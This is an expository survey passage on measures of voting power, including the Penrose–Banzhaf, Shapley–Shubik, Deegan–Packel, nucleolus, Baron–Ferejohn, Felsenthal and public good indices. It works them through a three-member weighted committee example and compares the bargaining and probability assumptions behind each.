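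Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss model on American presidential results by state from 1960 to 2000. They fitted a curve in which the winning margin varies with some power of the number of voters, n. The exponent would be −0.5 under the coin-toss model and 0 if the margin were unrelated to n. The best fit was −0.16. Elections to Congress and to state legislatures, and national elections in Europe, also gave exponents closer to 0 than to −0.5. The chance that one vote is decisive is therefore roughly proportional to 1/n, so making the electorate four times as large cuts that chance to about a quarter.

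The coin-toss model fails because voters' choices are correlated. A recession or a scandal shifts opinion across a whole region or country, and adding more voters does not average the shift away. To check this explanation, Gelman and colleagues took presidential votes by congressional district, removed the national swing from each election, and shuffled the districts at random into imaginary states. With the shared swings removed, the exponent was −0.494, almost exactly what the coin-toss model predicts.

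Penrose argued that a nation of 400 million should have ten times as many votes in a world assembly as a nation of 4 million, because ten is the square root of one hundred. But if the chance of a decisive vote falls as 1/n, fairness to individual citizens requires close to a hundred times as many. The Banzhaf measure and election forecasts also give different results for the American Electoral College. Miller (2009), in *A Priori Voting Power and the U.S. Electoral College*, uses the Banzhaf measure and finds that the winner-take-all rule gives voters in the largest states a substantial advantage, partly offset by the extra electoral votes of small states. Gelman and colleagues use election forecasts and find that a voter's chance of being decisive hardly varies with the size of the state.

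Leech defends ψ by arguing that every combination of votes should count because every voter has the right to choose freely. Gelman and colleagues accept that a constitution should ignore passing political patterns, and they do not propose giving Utah extra electoral votes for being reliably Republican. But they point out that a model can treat all voters alike without treating all combinations of votes as equally likely. A model in which neighbours tend to agree is just as impartial between voters, and one such model, Philip Straffin's, leads to the Shapley–Shubik index. Gelman and colleagues want an a priori model to be right on average about the kind of body it describes.

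For mass electorates their argument is stronger, since the pattern they found appears in every system they examined. Their test is weaker evidence about small committees, because it concerns the closeness of elections with many voters. Gelman himself used coin tosses for the nine voters and their blocs, reasoning that the model suits legislatures better than large electorates. Correlation can still matter a great deal in a small body. If B and C always vote alike, A has a swing only when both vote yes, so its chance of a swing falls from 3/4 to 1/2. When a committee has a voting record, it makes sense to calculate ψ first and then repeat the count with the observed frequencies of the divisions. The difference between the two results is the effect of the members' alliances and habits.

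De Raaij and colleagues keep the votes independent but let each member vote yes with a probability equal to the quota, instead of one half. When a decision needs three quarters of the vote, fair coins almost never bring a large board near the threshold, so the calculation rests on very rare events. Matching the probability to the quota makes close results common again and, in their tests on New York counties, makes undeserved vetoes like Victor's rare. The drawback is that members' calculated power can change even when the winning coalitions stay the same, as it does in their committee of three when the quota rises from 60% to 70%.

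## Calculating an expected share of the prize

Calculating P-power requires predicting how the members of a winning coalition would divide the prize. The voting rule determines only which coalitions can win, so every index of P-power needs an assumption about bargaining. In the committee where A has 3 votes, B and C have 2 each and the quota is 5, A's expected share of the prize ranges from 60 to the full 120, depending on which of the leading indices is used.

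### The Shapley–Shubik index

A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all orderings of the voters in which that voter is the pivot. Three voters can join the yes side in six orders.

| Order of joining | Running total of votes | Pivot |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3, 5, 7 | B |
| A, C, B | 3, 5, 7 | C |
| B, A, C | 2, 5, 7 | A |
| B, C, A | 2, 4, 7 | A |
| C, A, B | 2, 5, 7 | A |
| C, B, A | 2, 4, 7 | A |

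A is the pivot in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so the index is 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. If the prize is 120, A can expect 80, and B and C can expect 20 each.

Fifteen voters can join in more than a trillion orders, so for larger bodies it is easier to group the orders by coalition. Take each winning coalition that would lose if the voter left it. If the coalition has s of the n voters, the voter is the pivot that completes it in this fraction of all orders:

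(s − 1)! × (n − s)! / n!

Here n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. The first factor is the number of orders in which the members before the voter can join, and the second is the number of orders for those who come after. The voter's index, usually written φ (phi), is the sum of the fractions for all such coalitions. For A, the coalitions AB and AC contribute 1/6 each and ABC contributes 2/6, which again makes 2/3.

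### Axioms in place of a queue

The story people often use to justify the index does not match how anyone bargains. In it, voters queue in random order to support a bill, and the pivot collects the whole prize. If the order is B, A, C, then A takes all 120 and B gets nothing, although A's vote would have been useless without B's. Machover notes that Shapley and Shubik admitted that the queue was "just a convenient conceptual device". He is no more convinced by a later, more elaborate version of the queue, or by a model he developed with Felsenthal, in which voters answer a roll call. Straffin's model, in which the index is a probability, concerns influence and not the prize.

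Felsenthal and Machover therefore base the index on Shapley's 1953 axioms for cooperative games. Shapley had no theory of how several people bargain, so he listed conditions that a reasonable theory should satisfy. The players' shares must add up to the whole prize. Players with interchangeable roles must get equal shares, and a dummy must get nothing. The fourth condition, additivity, is that a player in two separate games should expect the sum of what each would bring on its own. Shapley proved that only one set of expected payoffs meets all four conditions.

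Additivity is a problem when applied only to voting rules, because a coalition that wins under both of two rules would collect two prizes, and a simple voting game has only one. In 1975 Dubey replaced additivity with a condition called transfer, which does apply to voting rules. Any two rules can be combined into a looser rule, under which a coalition wins if it wins under either, and a stricter rule, under which it must win under both. Transfer requires a voter's shares under the looser and stricter rules to add up to the same total as the voter's shares under the original two. With transfer in place of additivity, the Shapley–Shubik index is again the only index that meets all the conditions.

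The axioms give each member's share in the committee of three without using a queue. A proposal passes if A and B both support it or if A and C both do. This rule is the looser combination of two simpler rules, one requiring A and B and the other requiring A and C. The stricter combination requires all three members. The first three axioms determine the shares under both simpler rules and under the stricter combination.

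| Who must agree | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| A and C | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| All three | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The first two rows add up to 120, 60 and 60. Subtracting the third row leaves 80, 20 and 20.

The first three axioms are hard to dispute. Transfer is easier to doubt, because it is not obvious why people bargaining over a prize of 120 would respect a sum that involves three other voting rules. Felsenthal and Machover accept that the whole justification would fail if some other condition contradicted Shapley's axioms and was at least as reasonable, and they believe they have found one.

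### Equal shares in the coalitions with no one to spare

In *A new index of power for simple n-person games*, Deegan and Packel (1978) proposed an alternative based on three assumptions about bargaining. The first is that only minimal winning coalitions form, which are those that would lose if any member left. The others are that all of these coalitions are equally likely and that each divides the prize equally among its members.

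The committee has two minimal winning coalitions, AB and AC. A is in both, so it always gets 60. B and C each get 60 half the time, so each can expect 30.

Machover finds the first assumption plausible at first sight. If a coalition can win without one of its members, the others have a reason to promise that member nothing and keep more for themselves. The other two are harder to justify. In *An Axiomated Family of Power Indices for Simple n-Person Games*, Deegan and Packel dropped the assumption of equal likelihood and let coalitions form with other probabilities. In the committee of three, that would change how much B expects compared with C, but A would still get exactly 60 because the partners split the prize equally. A could surely hold out for more, since B and C are competing to be A's partner.

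The index can also give a larger share to a member with fewer votes. Suppose five members hold 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 votes and the quota is 5. The member with 2 votes belongs to two of the five minimal winning coalitions: one with two members and one with four. Each member with 1 vote belongs to three of them: two with three members and one with four. If the prize is 120, the member with 2 votes can expect 18, and each member with 1 vote can expect 22. Felsenthal and Machover think that the index's "rather grotesque pathologies" rule it out as a measure of power.

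### The nucleolus and the competition between B and C

The mathematician David Schmeidler introduced the nucleolus in 1969. It is based on the complaints coalitions could make about a proposed division of the prize. A winning coalition's complaint is the prize minus its members' combined share. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on.

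Suppose someone proposes the Shapley–Shubik division of 80, 20 and 20. A and B would receive a total of 100, but they could pass a proposal that gave them all 120, so their complaint is 20. A and C also have a complaint of 20. In general, the complaint of A and B equals C's share, and the complaint of A and C equals B's share. Both complaints disappear only if B and C get nothing, so the nucleolus gives A the whole 120.

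Competition between B and C would have this effect. Suppose that A and B have agreed to take 80 and 40. C would get nothing, so it has a reason to offer A a better deal, such as 90 for A and 30 for C. B can reply by asking for only 20. B and C would each rather accept a little less than be left out, so the bidding continues until neither asks for anything. A faces no such pressure because it has a veto. In *Key drivers of EU budget allocation*, Zaporozhets, García-Valiñas and Kurz compare the process to Bertrand competition, in which two firms selling the same product keep undercutting each other's price.

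The Shapley–Shubik index averages over every order of joining, without assuming that B and C bid against each other. In the order where B completes a coalition with A, it credits B with the full prize, even though C could have taken B's place.

B and C could avoid the bidding war by agreeing never to undercut each other. Together they can block anything A wants, just as A can block anything they want. If A and the pair then split the prize equally, A gets 60 and B and C get 30 each. The modified nucleolus, a variant that takes account of this power to block, gives the same shares. Such a pact would be fragile, because A could offer B 40 to break it and still keep 80. But cooperative game theory allows any group of players to make a binding agreement, so the conclusion that A gets everything depends on B and C not making one.

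*On the Nucleolus as a Power Index* (Montero, 2004) makes the best case for the nucleolus by treating shares as prices. Whoever forms a coalition pays each partner their price and keeps the rest. The prices are stable if nobody with a positive price is in greater demand than anyone else.

Montero considers a committee in which one member has 2 votes, three members have 1 each and the quota is 3. With a prize of 120, the Shapley–Shubik prices are 60 for the large member and 20 for each small one. A small member who needs 2 more votes can buy them from the large member for 60 or from the other two small members for 40, so no small member will approach the large one. At the nucleolus prices of 48 and 24, both options cost 48.

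In the Council of Ministers from 1958 to 1972, two medium countries with 2 votes each could similarly replace one large country with 4. Zaporozhets and colleagues calculate that the nucleolus gave each large country 25% and each medium one 12.5%. The Shapley–Shubik figures were 23.3% and 15%.

The drawback of the nucleolus is that it can give nothing to members who are not dummies. B and C are examples, and it can also happen when no member has a veto. In a committee with votes of 3, 2, 2 and 1 and a quota of 5, the nucleolus gives a third of the prize to each of the first three members and nothing to the last, even though the two members with 2 votes need the last member to win without the first. After the European Communities expanded in 1973, the nucleolus for the Council gave everything to the large countries. Montero replies that a price of zero makes sense when others can easily replace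 a member. That is reasonable for a price, but anyone who reports the nucleolus as power should explain that members who get nothing can still change results.

### Taking turns to propose

The political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn approached the problem differently in 1989 by specifying the bargaining procedure. A member chosen at random proposes a division of the prize, and everyone votes on it. If the proposal passes, the members receive their shares and the process ends. If it fails, another random draw picks a proposer, possibly the same one. Members value money less if it comes later, so a payment of 1 in the next round is worth δ (delta) now, where δ is at most 1.

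A member will accept any offer worth at least as much to them as waiting. The proposer therefore chooses the members who will accept the smallest total share of the prize and whose votes are enough to win, gives each of them exactly what waiting is worth to them, and keeps the rest.

Celik and Karabay (2016), in *Veto Players and Equilibrium Uniqueness in the Baron-Ferejohn Model*, solve the model for three members who are equally likely to propose, when one of them has a veto and needs one partner. This is the committee of A, B and C. The expected shares are

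A: (2 − δ) / (6 − 5δ)

B and C: 2(1 − δ) / (6 − 5δ) each

If δ is 0.8, A can expect 72, and B and C can expect 24 each. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 72 = 57.6 to A and 0.8 × 24 = 19.2 to B or C. When A proposes, it gives 19.2 to one of the others and keeps 100.8. When B or C proposes, it gives A 57.6 and keeps 62.4. A proposes a third of the time, so its average is (100.8 + 57.6 + 57.6)/3, which is 72. A never receives 72 itself, because an index of P-power is an average over outcomes that may differ widely.

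A's share depends heavily on how patient the members are. It is 40 if they place no value on later rounds, because whoever proposes first can take everything. It rises to 88 when δ is 0.9 and approaches 120 as δ approaches 1. Patient members lose little by waiting, so A can refuse a poor offer and wait for its own turn to propose. A's share equals the Shapley–Shubik figure of 80 when δ is 6/7, but this isn't evidence for the index, because the voting rule doesn't determine δ.

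The model also requires each member's probability of being the proposer, which the voting rule does not specify. In Montero's committee of one large and three small members, if delay does not reduce the value of the prize, expected payoffs equal the nucleolus shares whenever the large member's chance of proposing is at most 1/2. They equal the Shapley–Shubik shares only if that chance is exactly 3/5. Montero (2001), in *The Nucleolus as a Consistent Power Index in Noncooperative Majority Games*, proves more generally that if each member's chance of proposing equals its nucleolus share, so does its expected payoff. The Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices do not have this property.

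Montero concludes that the nucleolus has a firmer basis in bargaining than the Shapley–Shubik index. The bargaining procedures that lead to the Shapley value tend either not to apply to voting games or to require unanimous agreement, which is odd for a committee that decides by majority. This argument has some force, but the 2001 result is partly circular, because the right to propose is a source of power that the model takes as given.

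The model also doesn't always predict a single division. According to Celik and Karabay, Baron and Ferejohn found that when at least five sufficiently patient members decide by majority, any division can be an equilibrium if members can punish one another for past behaviour. To get a definite answer, users of the model assume that members ignore the past and respond only to the current proposal, which may not be true of colleagues who have worked together for years.

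In *Postulates and paradoxes of voting power in a noncooperative setting*, Montero shows that the model's expected payoffs, even when definite, break several conditions that Felsenthal and Machover consider essential for a measure of power. One reason is that a dummy, a voter whose vote never changes the outcome, can sometimes get a turn to propose, offer a winning coalition enough of the prize to get its votes, and keep the rest.

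### Felsenthal's six requirements

Felsenthal (2016), in *A Well-Behaved Index of a Priori P-Power for Simple N-Person Games*, argued that every earlier index of P-power breaks at least one requirement that a reasonable measure should meet. Besides requiring that the shares add up to the whole prize, he set six conditions:

1. A dummy gets nothing, and a member who can decide everything alone gets the whole prize. A member with a veto gets at least as much as a member without one.
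2. A member with more votes never gets less than a member with fewer.
3. A member who gives votes to another member, with the quota unchanged, does not gain by it.
4. A member who takes over another member's votes does not lose by it.
5. If the smallest winning coalition has k members, a member with a veto gets at least 1/k of the prize.
6. If a new member joins whose consent every proposal needs, and the rule otherwise stays the same, the original members' shares keep the same proportions to one another.

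Deegan and Packel's index fails the second requirement in the five-member committee above. The Banzhaf index fails the fourth requirement in the 1995 example, where a voter's index fell after the voter gained a vote. The Shapley–Shubik index fails the sixth requirement, as *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) confirms.

That last failure appears when a member D with a veto joins the committee of three. A proposal now needs D, A and either B or C. The Shapley–Shubik index gives A and D 50 each and B and C 10 each. A's share rises from four times B's to five times B's, although D's veto restricts everyone equally. In some committees, adding a member with a veto even reverses which of two original members gets more.

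Some odd results are not serious objections. Montero repeats an example from Felsenthal and Machover in which five members have 5, 3, 1, 1 and 1 votes and the quota rises from 6 to 8. The largest member gains a veto, but its Shapley–Shubik share falls from 60% to 55%. With a quota of 6, the largest member can win with any one colleague. With a quota of 8, it needs either the second-largest member or all three small ones, so it is not surprising that the second-largest member can demand more.

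Felsenthal's own index starts from the idea that people who want a large share will look for as few partners as possible. He also expects small groups to reach agreement more easily. He therefore counts only the winning coalitions with the fewest members, treats them as equally likely and divides the prize equally within each. A member's index is

(number of smallest winning coalitions that include the member) / (number of smallest winning coalitions × number of members in each)

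In the committee of three, the smallest winning coalitions are AB and AC. A belongs to both, so its index is 2/(2 × 2), or 1/2. B and C belong to one each, so each has an index of 1/4. The shares are 60, 30 and 30, the same as Deegan and Packel's, because both of the committee's minimal winning coalitions have two members. If D joins with a veto, the shares become 40 for A, 40 for D and 20 each for B and C. A still gets twice as much as B, which satisfies the sixth requirement.

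Felsenthal left open whether any other index meets all six requirements, and by 2023 mathematicians had found one. It gives each member with a veto 1/k and divides the rest equally among the other members who are not dummies. If nobody has a veto, everyone except the dummies gets an equal share. In the committee of three, this index agrees with Felsenthal's. In the committee with votes of 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1, a quota of 5 and a prize of 120, it gives each member 24, which is very different from the division under Felsenthal's index.

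| Index | Member with 3 votes | Member with 2 votes | Each member with 1 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik | 54 | 24 | 14 |
| Deegan–Packel | 36 | 18 | 22 |
| Felsenthal | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Equal shares without a veto | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The last two rows both satisfy all six requirements, as does any weighted average of the two. So although the requirements exclude many bad answers, they do little to identify a good one. Felsenthal's index also gives nothing to the three small members, who are not dummies, and gives the two larger members equal shares although the largest has more possible partners.

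The same work includes a proof that no index can satisfy both Dubey's four axioms and the sixth requirement. Only the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies the four axioms, and it fails the requirement. Anyone who finds the requirement compelling must therefore give up one of the axioms, and transfer is the obvious candidate. Felsenthal's index violates transfer but is the only index that satisfies the other three axioms and a narrower version of transfer, which concerns only the smallest winning coalitions.

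Felsenthal's index ignores existing alliances between voters. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) adds them in a two-stage calculation. First, the alliances bargain with one another as if each were a single voter, and only the winning sets with the fewest alliances count. Then each alliance divides its share among its members, and again only the smallest groups that could secure the win count.

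Suppose that A and B form an alliance before the committee meets. The alliance can win the whole prize without C but needs both its members to do so, so A and B get 60 each and C gets nothing. This doubles B's expected share but leaves A's unchanged, so on this measure A has no reason to commit early. If B and C form an alliance instead, the shares stay at 60, 30 and 30. Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues apply the index to the International Monetary Fund as it stood in March 2025 and find that alliances would substantially change the distribution of power. Their figures are not strictly a priori, because someone has to specify the alliances.

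### Why no index has won, and what to report

Felsenthal and Machover trace the disagreement to the lack of a convincing general theory of bargaining among more than two people. When two people need each other to win a fixed prize and are otherwise alike, the natural prediction is an equal split. Adding a third person gives at least one of them an alternative partner. The split then depends on who can make the first offer, how much each person loses by waiting, and whether rivals can form a pact. The voting rule does not include these facts, and better mathematics cannot supply them.

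Felsenthal and Machover have doubts about P-power itself, but they consider the Shapley–Shubik index the best candidate for measuring it. Zaporozhets and colleagues prefer the nucleolus for dividing a budget. Experiments have not settled the matter, and *The nucleolus of large majority games* (2014) describes the laboratory evidence on the nucleolus as mixed.

It is sensible to report a range and state the assumption behind each figure. The range for the committee of three, with a prize of 120, is shown below.

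| Method | A | B | C | Main assumption about bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baron–Ferejohn, δ = 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | The first proposer can take everything |
| Deegan–Packel and Felsenthal | 60 | 30 | 30 | A and its partner split equally |
| Baron–Ferejohn, δ = 0.8 | 72 | 24 | 24 | Delay is costly and proposers are random |
| Shapley–Shubik | 80 | 20 | 20 | Shapley's axioms hold |
| Baron–Ferejohn, δ = 0.9 | 88 | 16 | 16 | Delay is less costly |
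| Nucleolus | 120 | 0 | 0 | B and C undercut each other freely |

The rows rest on assumptions that can't all be true of the same committee, so there is no particular reason to trust their average or to treat the range as a margin of error around its midpoint. Facts about the committee can narrow the range. If B and C belong to the same party and never bid against each other, the nucleolus is a poor guide and A should expect something closer to 60. If they are rivals and the members can negotiate for months with little harm from the delay, A should expect most of the prize. If the budget lapses at midnight and there is time for only one proposal, the right to make that proposal matters more than A's veto.

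## Whether each index belongs to only one notion

Felsenthal and Machover pair the two leading indices with different notions of power, the Penrose–Banzhaf measure with I-power and the Shapley–Shubik index with P-power. If they are right, choosing an index also means choosing which notion to measure. Turnovec and colleagues argue instead that either index can measure either notion.

### Two derivations for each index

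The argument that the Banzhaf index can divide a prize starts from cooperative games. One way to calculate a player's payoff in such a game is to take a weighted sum of what the player adds to each coalition. In a simple voting game, a member adds the whole prize to a coalition that wins only with that member's help, and adds nothing to any other. Shapley's weights depend on the size of the coalition. Giving every coalition the same weight, chosen so that the payoffs add up to the prize, produces the Banzhaf index.

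In the committee where A has 3 votes, B and C have 2 each and the quota is 5, A is essential to three winning coalitions, and B and C to one each. If a prize of 120 is split in proportion to these counts, A gets 72 and B and C get 24 each.

Turnovec and colleagues derive the Shapley–Shubik index as a measure of influence, with a calculation that involves no prize. They rank the members by how strongly they support a proposal. Suppose B is the keenest, followed by A and then C. If A votes yes, B does too, and the proposal passes. If A votes no, so does C, and the proposal fails. The result always matches A's vote, so A is the pivot. If all rankings are equally likely, a member's index is the probability of being the pivot.

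This ranking makes more sense than the usual story of voters in a queue, because members differ in enthusiasm however they vote. In *On subgame consistency of the Shapley-Shubik power index*, Haimanko (2025) points out that a queue has no clear pivot if members vote secretly or all at once, and that members who can see the queue have a reason to try to get the pivotal place.

Turnovec and colleagues rightly conclude that the Shapley–Shubik index's origin in game theory is no reason to reject it as a measure of influence. Their derivation of the index as a measure of influence is stronger than their other derivation, and Felsenthal and Machover accept a version of it. Machover argues that a model or set of axioms must connect a formula to an intuitive notion and must itself make sense in terms of that notion. For the other derivation, Turnovec and colleagues give no reason why people bargaining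 over a prize of 120 would value every essential contribution equally.

### Straffin's model on the committee of three

That version comes from Philip Straffin, who published two theorems in 1977 about voters who each vote yes with some probability. Petróczy and Csató (2026) summarise them in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*. If each voter has a separate probability, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a voter's chance of being decisive equals the Penrose–Banzhaf measure. If all voters share one unknown probability p, again with every value equally likely, that chance equals the Shapley–Shubik index. Petróczy and Csató interpret p as the proposal's acceptability, which is close to 1 for a proposal that appeals to everyone, around 0.5 for a controversial one and close to 0 for an unreasonable one.

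In the committee of three, A is decisive unless B and C both vote no, which happens with probability (1 − p)². A's chance of being decisive is therefore

1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²

Suppose each voter independently votes yes with probability p. A is decisive when at least one of B and C votes yes, which has probability 0.99 if p is 0.9 and 0.19 if p is 0.1. The average over all values of p from 0 to 1 is 2/3. B is decisive when A votes yes and C votes no, which has probability p(1 − p) and averages 1/6. These two averages are A's and B's Shapley–Shubik values. If each voter instead decides by an independent coin toss, so that p is always 1/2, the chance of being decisive is 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B.

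| Votes of B and C | Does A have a swing? | Probability with coin tosses | Probability with a shared p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| B yes, C no | yes | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| B no, C yes | yes | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Both no | no | 1/4 | 1/3 |

A has a swing in the same three cases under both assumptions, but the cases have different probabilities. When B and C share p, they agree two thirds of the time instead of half, so they are more likely to both vote no, in which case A cannot change the outcome. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* expresses both indices in general as sums over the same swings with different weights.

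In Straffin's model, each Shapley–Shubik value is the probability that a member is decisive, even though the values always add up to 1, as shares do. In Machover's two committees of seven, the index is 1/7 under both unanimity and majority rule. Suppose all members have the same probability p of voting yes, and p is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The chance that the other six all vote yes is p⁶, and the chance that they split three against three is 20p³(1 − p)³. Both average 1/7, so a member would be decisive equally often under the two rules. Six yes votes are rare when members vote by coin toss, but fairly common when some proposals appeal to everyone.

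Machover agrees that Straffin's model concerns influence, since it has no payoffs or bargaining and works for a secret ballot. But he denies that the resulting measure is a priori. In his view, an a priori measure assumes total ignorance of how voters lean and interact, whereas Straffin's voters behave "as clones, in a highly correlated way".

Calling the voters "clones" exaggerates how alike they have to be. Suppose each member accepts any tax rate up to some limit, and these limits are independent random draws from the same range. The proposed rate is also drawn at random from that range, and members vote yes if it is within their limits. The votes then follow Straffin's model exactly. They are correlated even though the limits are independent, because nearly everyone accepts a low rate and almost no one accepts a high one.

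The disagreement is therefore largely about proposals. Treating votes as coin tosses implies that no proposal is more popular than any other. A shared p lets popularity vary but doesn't specify which members are allies. Machover is right that this adds something to the voting rule, but it adds much less than a record of how particular members vote.

### Delegates who choose a point on a scale

Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2016), in *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule*, also arrive at the Shapley–Shubik index without a prize. In their model, an assembly with one delegate per constituency chooses a policy on a scale, such as a tax rate. Each citizen's preferred policy combines a part common to the whole constituency with a personal part. Each delegate adopts the constituency's median preference, and opinions in different constituencies are independent.

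In a large constituency, the personal parts have little effect on the median, so the common part largely determines the delegate's position. Because the common parts all come from the same distribution, every order of the delegates along the scale is almost equally likely. The delegate whose votes complete a winning coalition, counting from one end of the scale, determines the policy. A delegate's chance of doing so therefore approaches the Shapley–Shubik index. Delegates with 3, 2 and 2 votes and a quota of 5 would determine the policy about 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 of the time.

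This result changes what counts as fair representation. A citizen's chance of being the median in a constituency is 1 divided by its population, so to give all citizens equal influence, the delegates' Shapley–Shubik values should be proportional to population, not to its square root as Penrose's rule requires. Making the votes proportional to population may not achieve this. Kurz and colleagues give an example of four constituencies with 42%, 25%, 24% and 9% of the population, deciding by simple majority. If votes match population, the index is 50% for the largest and 16.7% for each of the others. Votes of 40%, 25%, 25% and 10% give index values of 41.7%, 25%, 25% and 8.3%, which are much closer to the population shares.

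Kurz and colleagues assume in their model that delegates represent their constituents faithfully, and they ignore differences in turnout between social groups. They also acknowledge that "decisive" has a weaker meaning when a decision needs more than a simple majority. Several policies may then survive a vote, and the model selects the one preferred by the least enthusiastic delegate whose support is necessary for change. The model measures influence over where a policy falls on a scale, which is broader than I-power as Felsenthal and Machover define it but is still influence over an outcome that applies to everyone.

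### Holler's public good index

The economist Manfred Holler's public good index counts only minimal winning coalitions. A member's score is the number of these coalitions they belong to, and their index is that score divided by the total of all members' scores. In the committee of three, this gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the same as Deegan and Packel's index. But Deegan and Packel divide one unit among the members of each coalition, whereas Holler gives every member a whole unit, because people can share a public good without using it up.

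Felsenthal and Machover call the index a "hybrid" of the two notions, and Machover argues that the story behind it is incoherent. In the story, a coalition produces a public good that costs nothing to share, but only members of a minimal winning coalition may enjoy it, to exclude free riders. If sharing costs nothing, the members have no reason to exclude anyone. Machover also gives a problem case in which four members have 3, 2, 1 and 1 votes and the quota is 4. If the first three vote yes, the first could have won with either the second or the third, so it is unclear which of those two may enjoy the good.

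Holler (2019), in *The Story of the Poor Public Good Index*, replies that the index measures I-power and should never have been classed with P-power. Outsiders may also enjoy the good, but this is luck, because they had no influence on whether it was produced. The index counts only minimal winning coalitions because each of their members is necessary for success. Holler also accuses Felsenthal and Machover of inconsistency. They say that Luther Martin, a Maryland politician who tried to measure the voting power of American states in the 1780s, broadly had I-power in mind, but that his measure most resembles Holler's.

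This reply explains who may enjoy the good, but not why a measure of influence should ignore larger coalitions in which somebody is still necessary. When A, B and C all vote yes, A alone could defeat the proposal by switching, but Holler's index does not count this. Like Deegan and Packel's index, it can also rank members in the wrong order. With votes of 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 and a quota of 5, it gives the member with 2 votes 2/15 and each member with 1 vote 3/15, although the member with 2 votes has a swing in 5 of the 16 ways the others can vote and a member with 1 vote in only 3.

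Holler (2011), in *Pathology or Revelation?*, suggests that such reversals may usefully signal that a decision is unusual. In his example, a lake becomes polluted if person 1 pollutes it or if at least three of four other people do. The smallest groups that can pollute the lake are person 1 alone and any three of the others, so person 1 gets 1/13 of the index and each of the others gets 3/13. The smallest groups that can keep the lake clean consist of person 1 and two others, which gives person 1 a third and each of the others a sixth. The Banzhaf index gives each person the same value in both cases. Holler thinks the difference may show that somebody has asked the wrong question. But an index that gives the smallest value to the only person who can pollute the lake alone is a poor measure of influence over pollution. Even Kurz, who wants to keep the index in use, writes in *Which Criteria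 Qualify Power Indices for Applications?* that he has seen no convincing explanation of what the reversals detect.

The index supports Turnovec's view that one formula can serve more than one notion of power. In *Two Stories, One Power Index*, Holler (1998) shows that the index has the same mathematical properties as a measure of bargaining over shares of a private prize.

### Credit for partial contributions

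The Penrose–Banzhaf measure also has a rival as a measure of influence. Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, argue that a voter can help bring about a result without being decisive. If all three members of a committee vote yes under majority rule, the proposal passes because of their votes, but none of them has a swing, so the Penrose–Banzhaf measure gives none of them credit for the result.

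Their Recursive Measure gives a voter a credit of 1 for being decisive, 0 for being on the losing side, and partial credit for being on the winning side but not decisive. The partial credit is the average of the credits the voter would get in each case where a single voter on the winning side switches without changing the result. If the voter is still on the winning side without being decisive in one of those cases, the credit for that case is calculated the same way. In the 3–0 vote, any of the three members could switch and leave a 2–1 majority. A given member would be decisive in two of those three cases, so the credit is 2/3. The measure is the voter's average credit over all possible divisions.

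In the committee where A has 3 votes, suppose all three members vote yes. B is not decisive, because A and C have enough votes without it. Either B or C could switch without defeating the proposal. B would get a credit of 1 if C switched, because B would then be decisive, and 0 if B itself switched, so its credit is the average, 1/2. Averaging over all eight divisions gives A a score of 5/6 and B and C 17/48 each, compared with 3/4 and 1/4 on the Penrose–Banzhaf measure.

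These figures are expected contributions, not probabilities of changing the result. They help assign responsibility after a unanimous vote, when counting only swings would hold no one responsible, but are less useful to a lobbyist who wants to know how often changing B's vote would change the outcome. In *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power*, Abizadeh and Vetta find that their measure meets all five of their conditions on members with vetoes, while Penrose–Banzhaf fails four and Shapley–Shubik fails two. The choice of measure still depends on whether someone is asking about responsibility or about the chance of changing a result.

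### Shapley–Shubik without a fixed total

Haimanko, an economist at Ben-Gurion University, accepts the distinction between I-power and P-power but looks for a justification of the Shapley–Shubik index that does not start from a prize. Haimanko keeps the dummy and transfer axioms and replaces the requirement that the members' values add up to 1 with a condition about what happens when a member drops out.

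Suppose one member, chosen at random, drops out, and the others can pass a proposal only if they could have passed it without that member's vote. The condition requires a member's power in the full committee to equal its average power across the smaller committees that could result. In a three-member committee with majority rule, each member has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. If one member drops out, the other two must agree to pass a proposal, and each has an index of 1/2. A member's index is therefore 1/2 in the two cases where someone else drops out and 0 in the case where it drops out itself, for an average of 1/3. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure fails the condition because it gives each member 1/2 in the full committee but also averages 1/3 across the smaller ones.

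The condition does not apply where someone has a veto, as A does in the committee of three, because nothing could pass if that member dropped out. Haimanko requires only that, for each possible group of members and each member of the group, the condition holds under at least one suitable voting rule. Together with the other two axioms, this requirement singles out the Shapley–Shubik index. The total of 1 then follows from the axioms and does not have to be assumed.

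This proves that the index can be derived without assuming a fixed total, but it is weaker evidence that the index measures influence. A member who may be the one to drop out can reasonably expect to lose influence on average, as the Penrose–Banzhaf measure implies. Under the Shapley–Shubik index, the member's gains when others drop out exactly cancel the loss from dropping out. If the condition holds for every member under the same rule, total power in the full committee must also equal the average total in the smaller ones. This is close to the fixed-total assumption that Haimanko wanted to avoid.

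### What to state alongside the number

Turnovec and colleagues are right that a formula doesn't determine what it measures, but influence and prize remain different questions even when they have the same numerical answer. A's Shapley–Shubik index of 2/3 can be its chance of being decisive when all members have the same unknown probability of voting yes, or the fraction of the budget of 120 that it can expect under Shapley's axioms. If somebody cancels the budget, A has no expected share, but its chance of being decisive is still 2/3. If the members' votes instead become independent coin tosses, A's chance of being decisive rises to 3/4, but its expected share stays at 80, because Shapley's axioms don't depend on how likely anyone is to vote yes.

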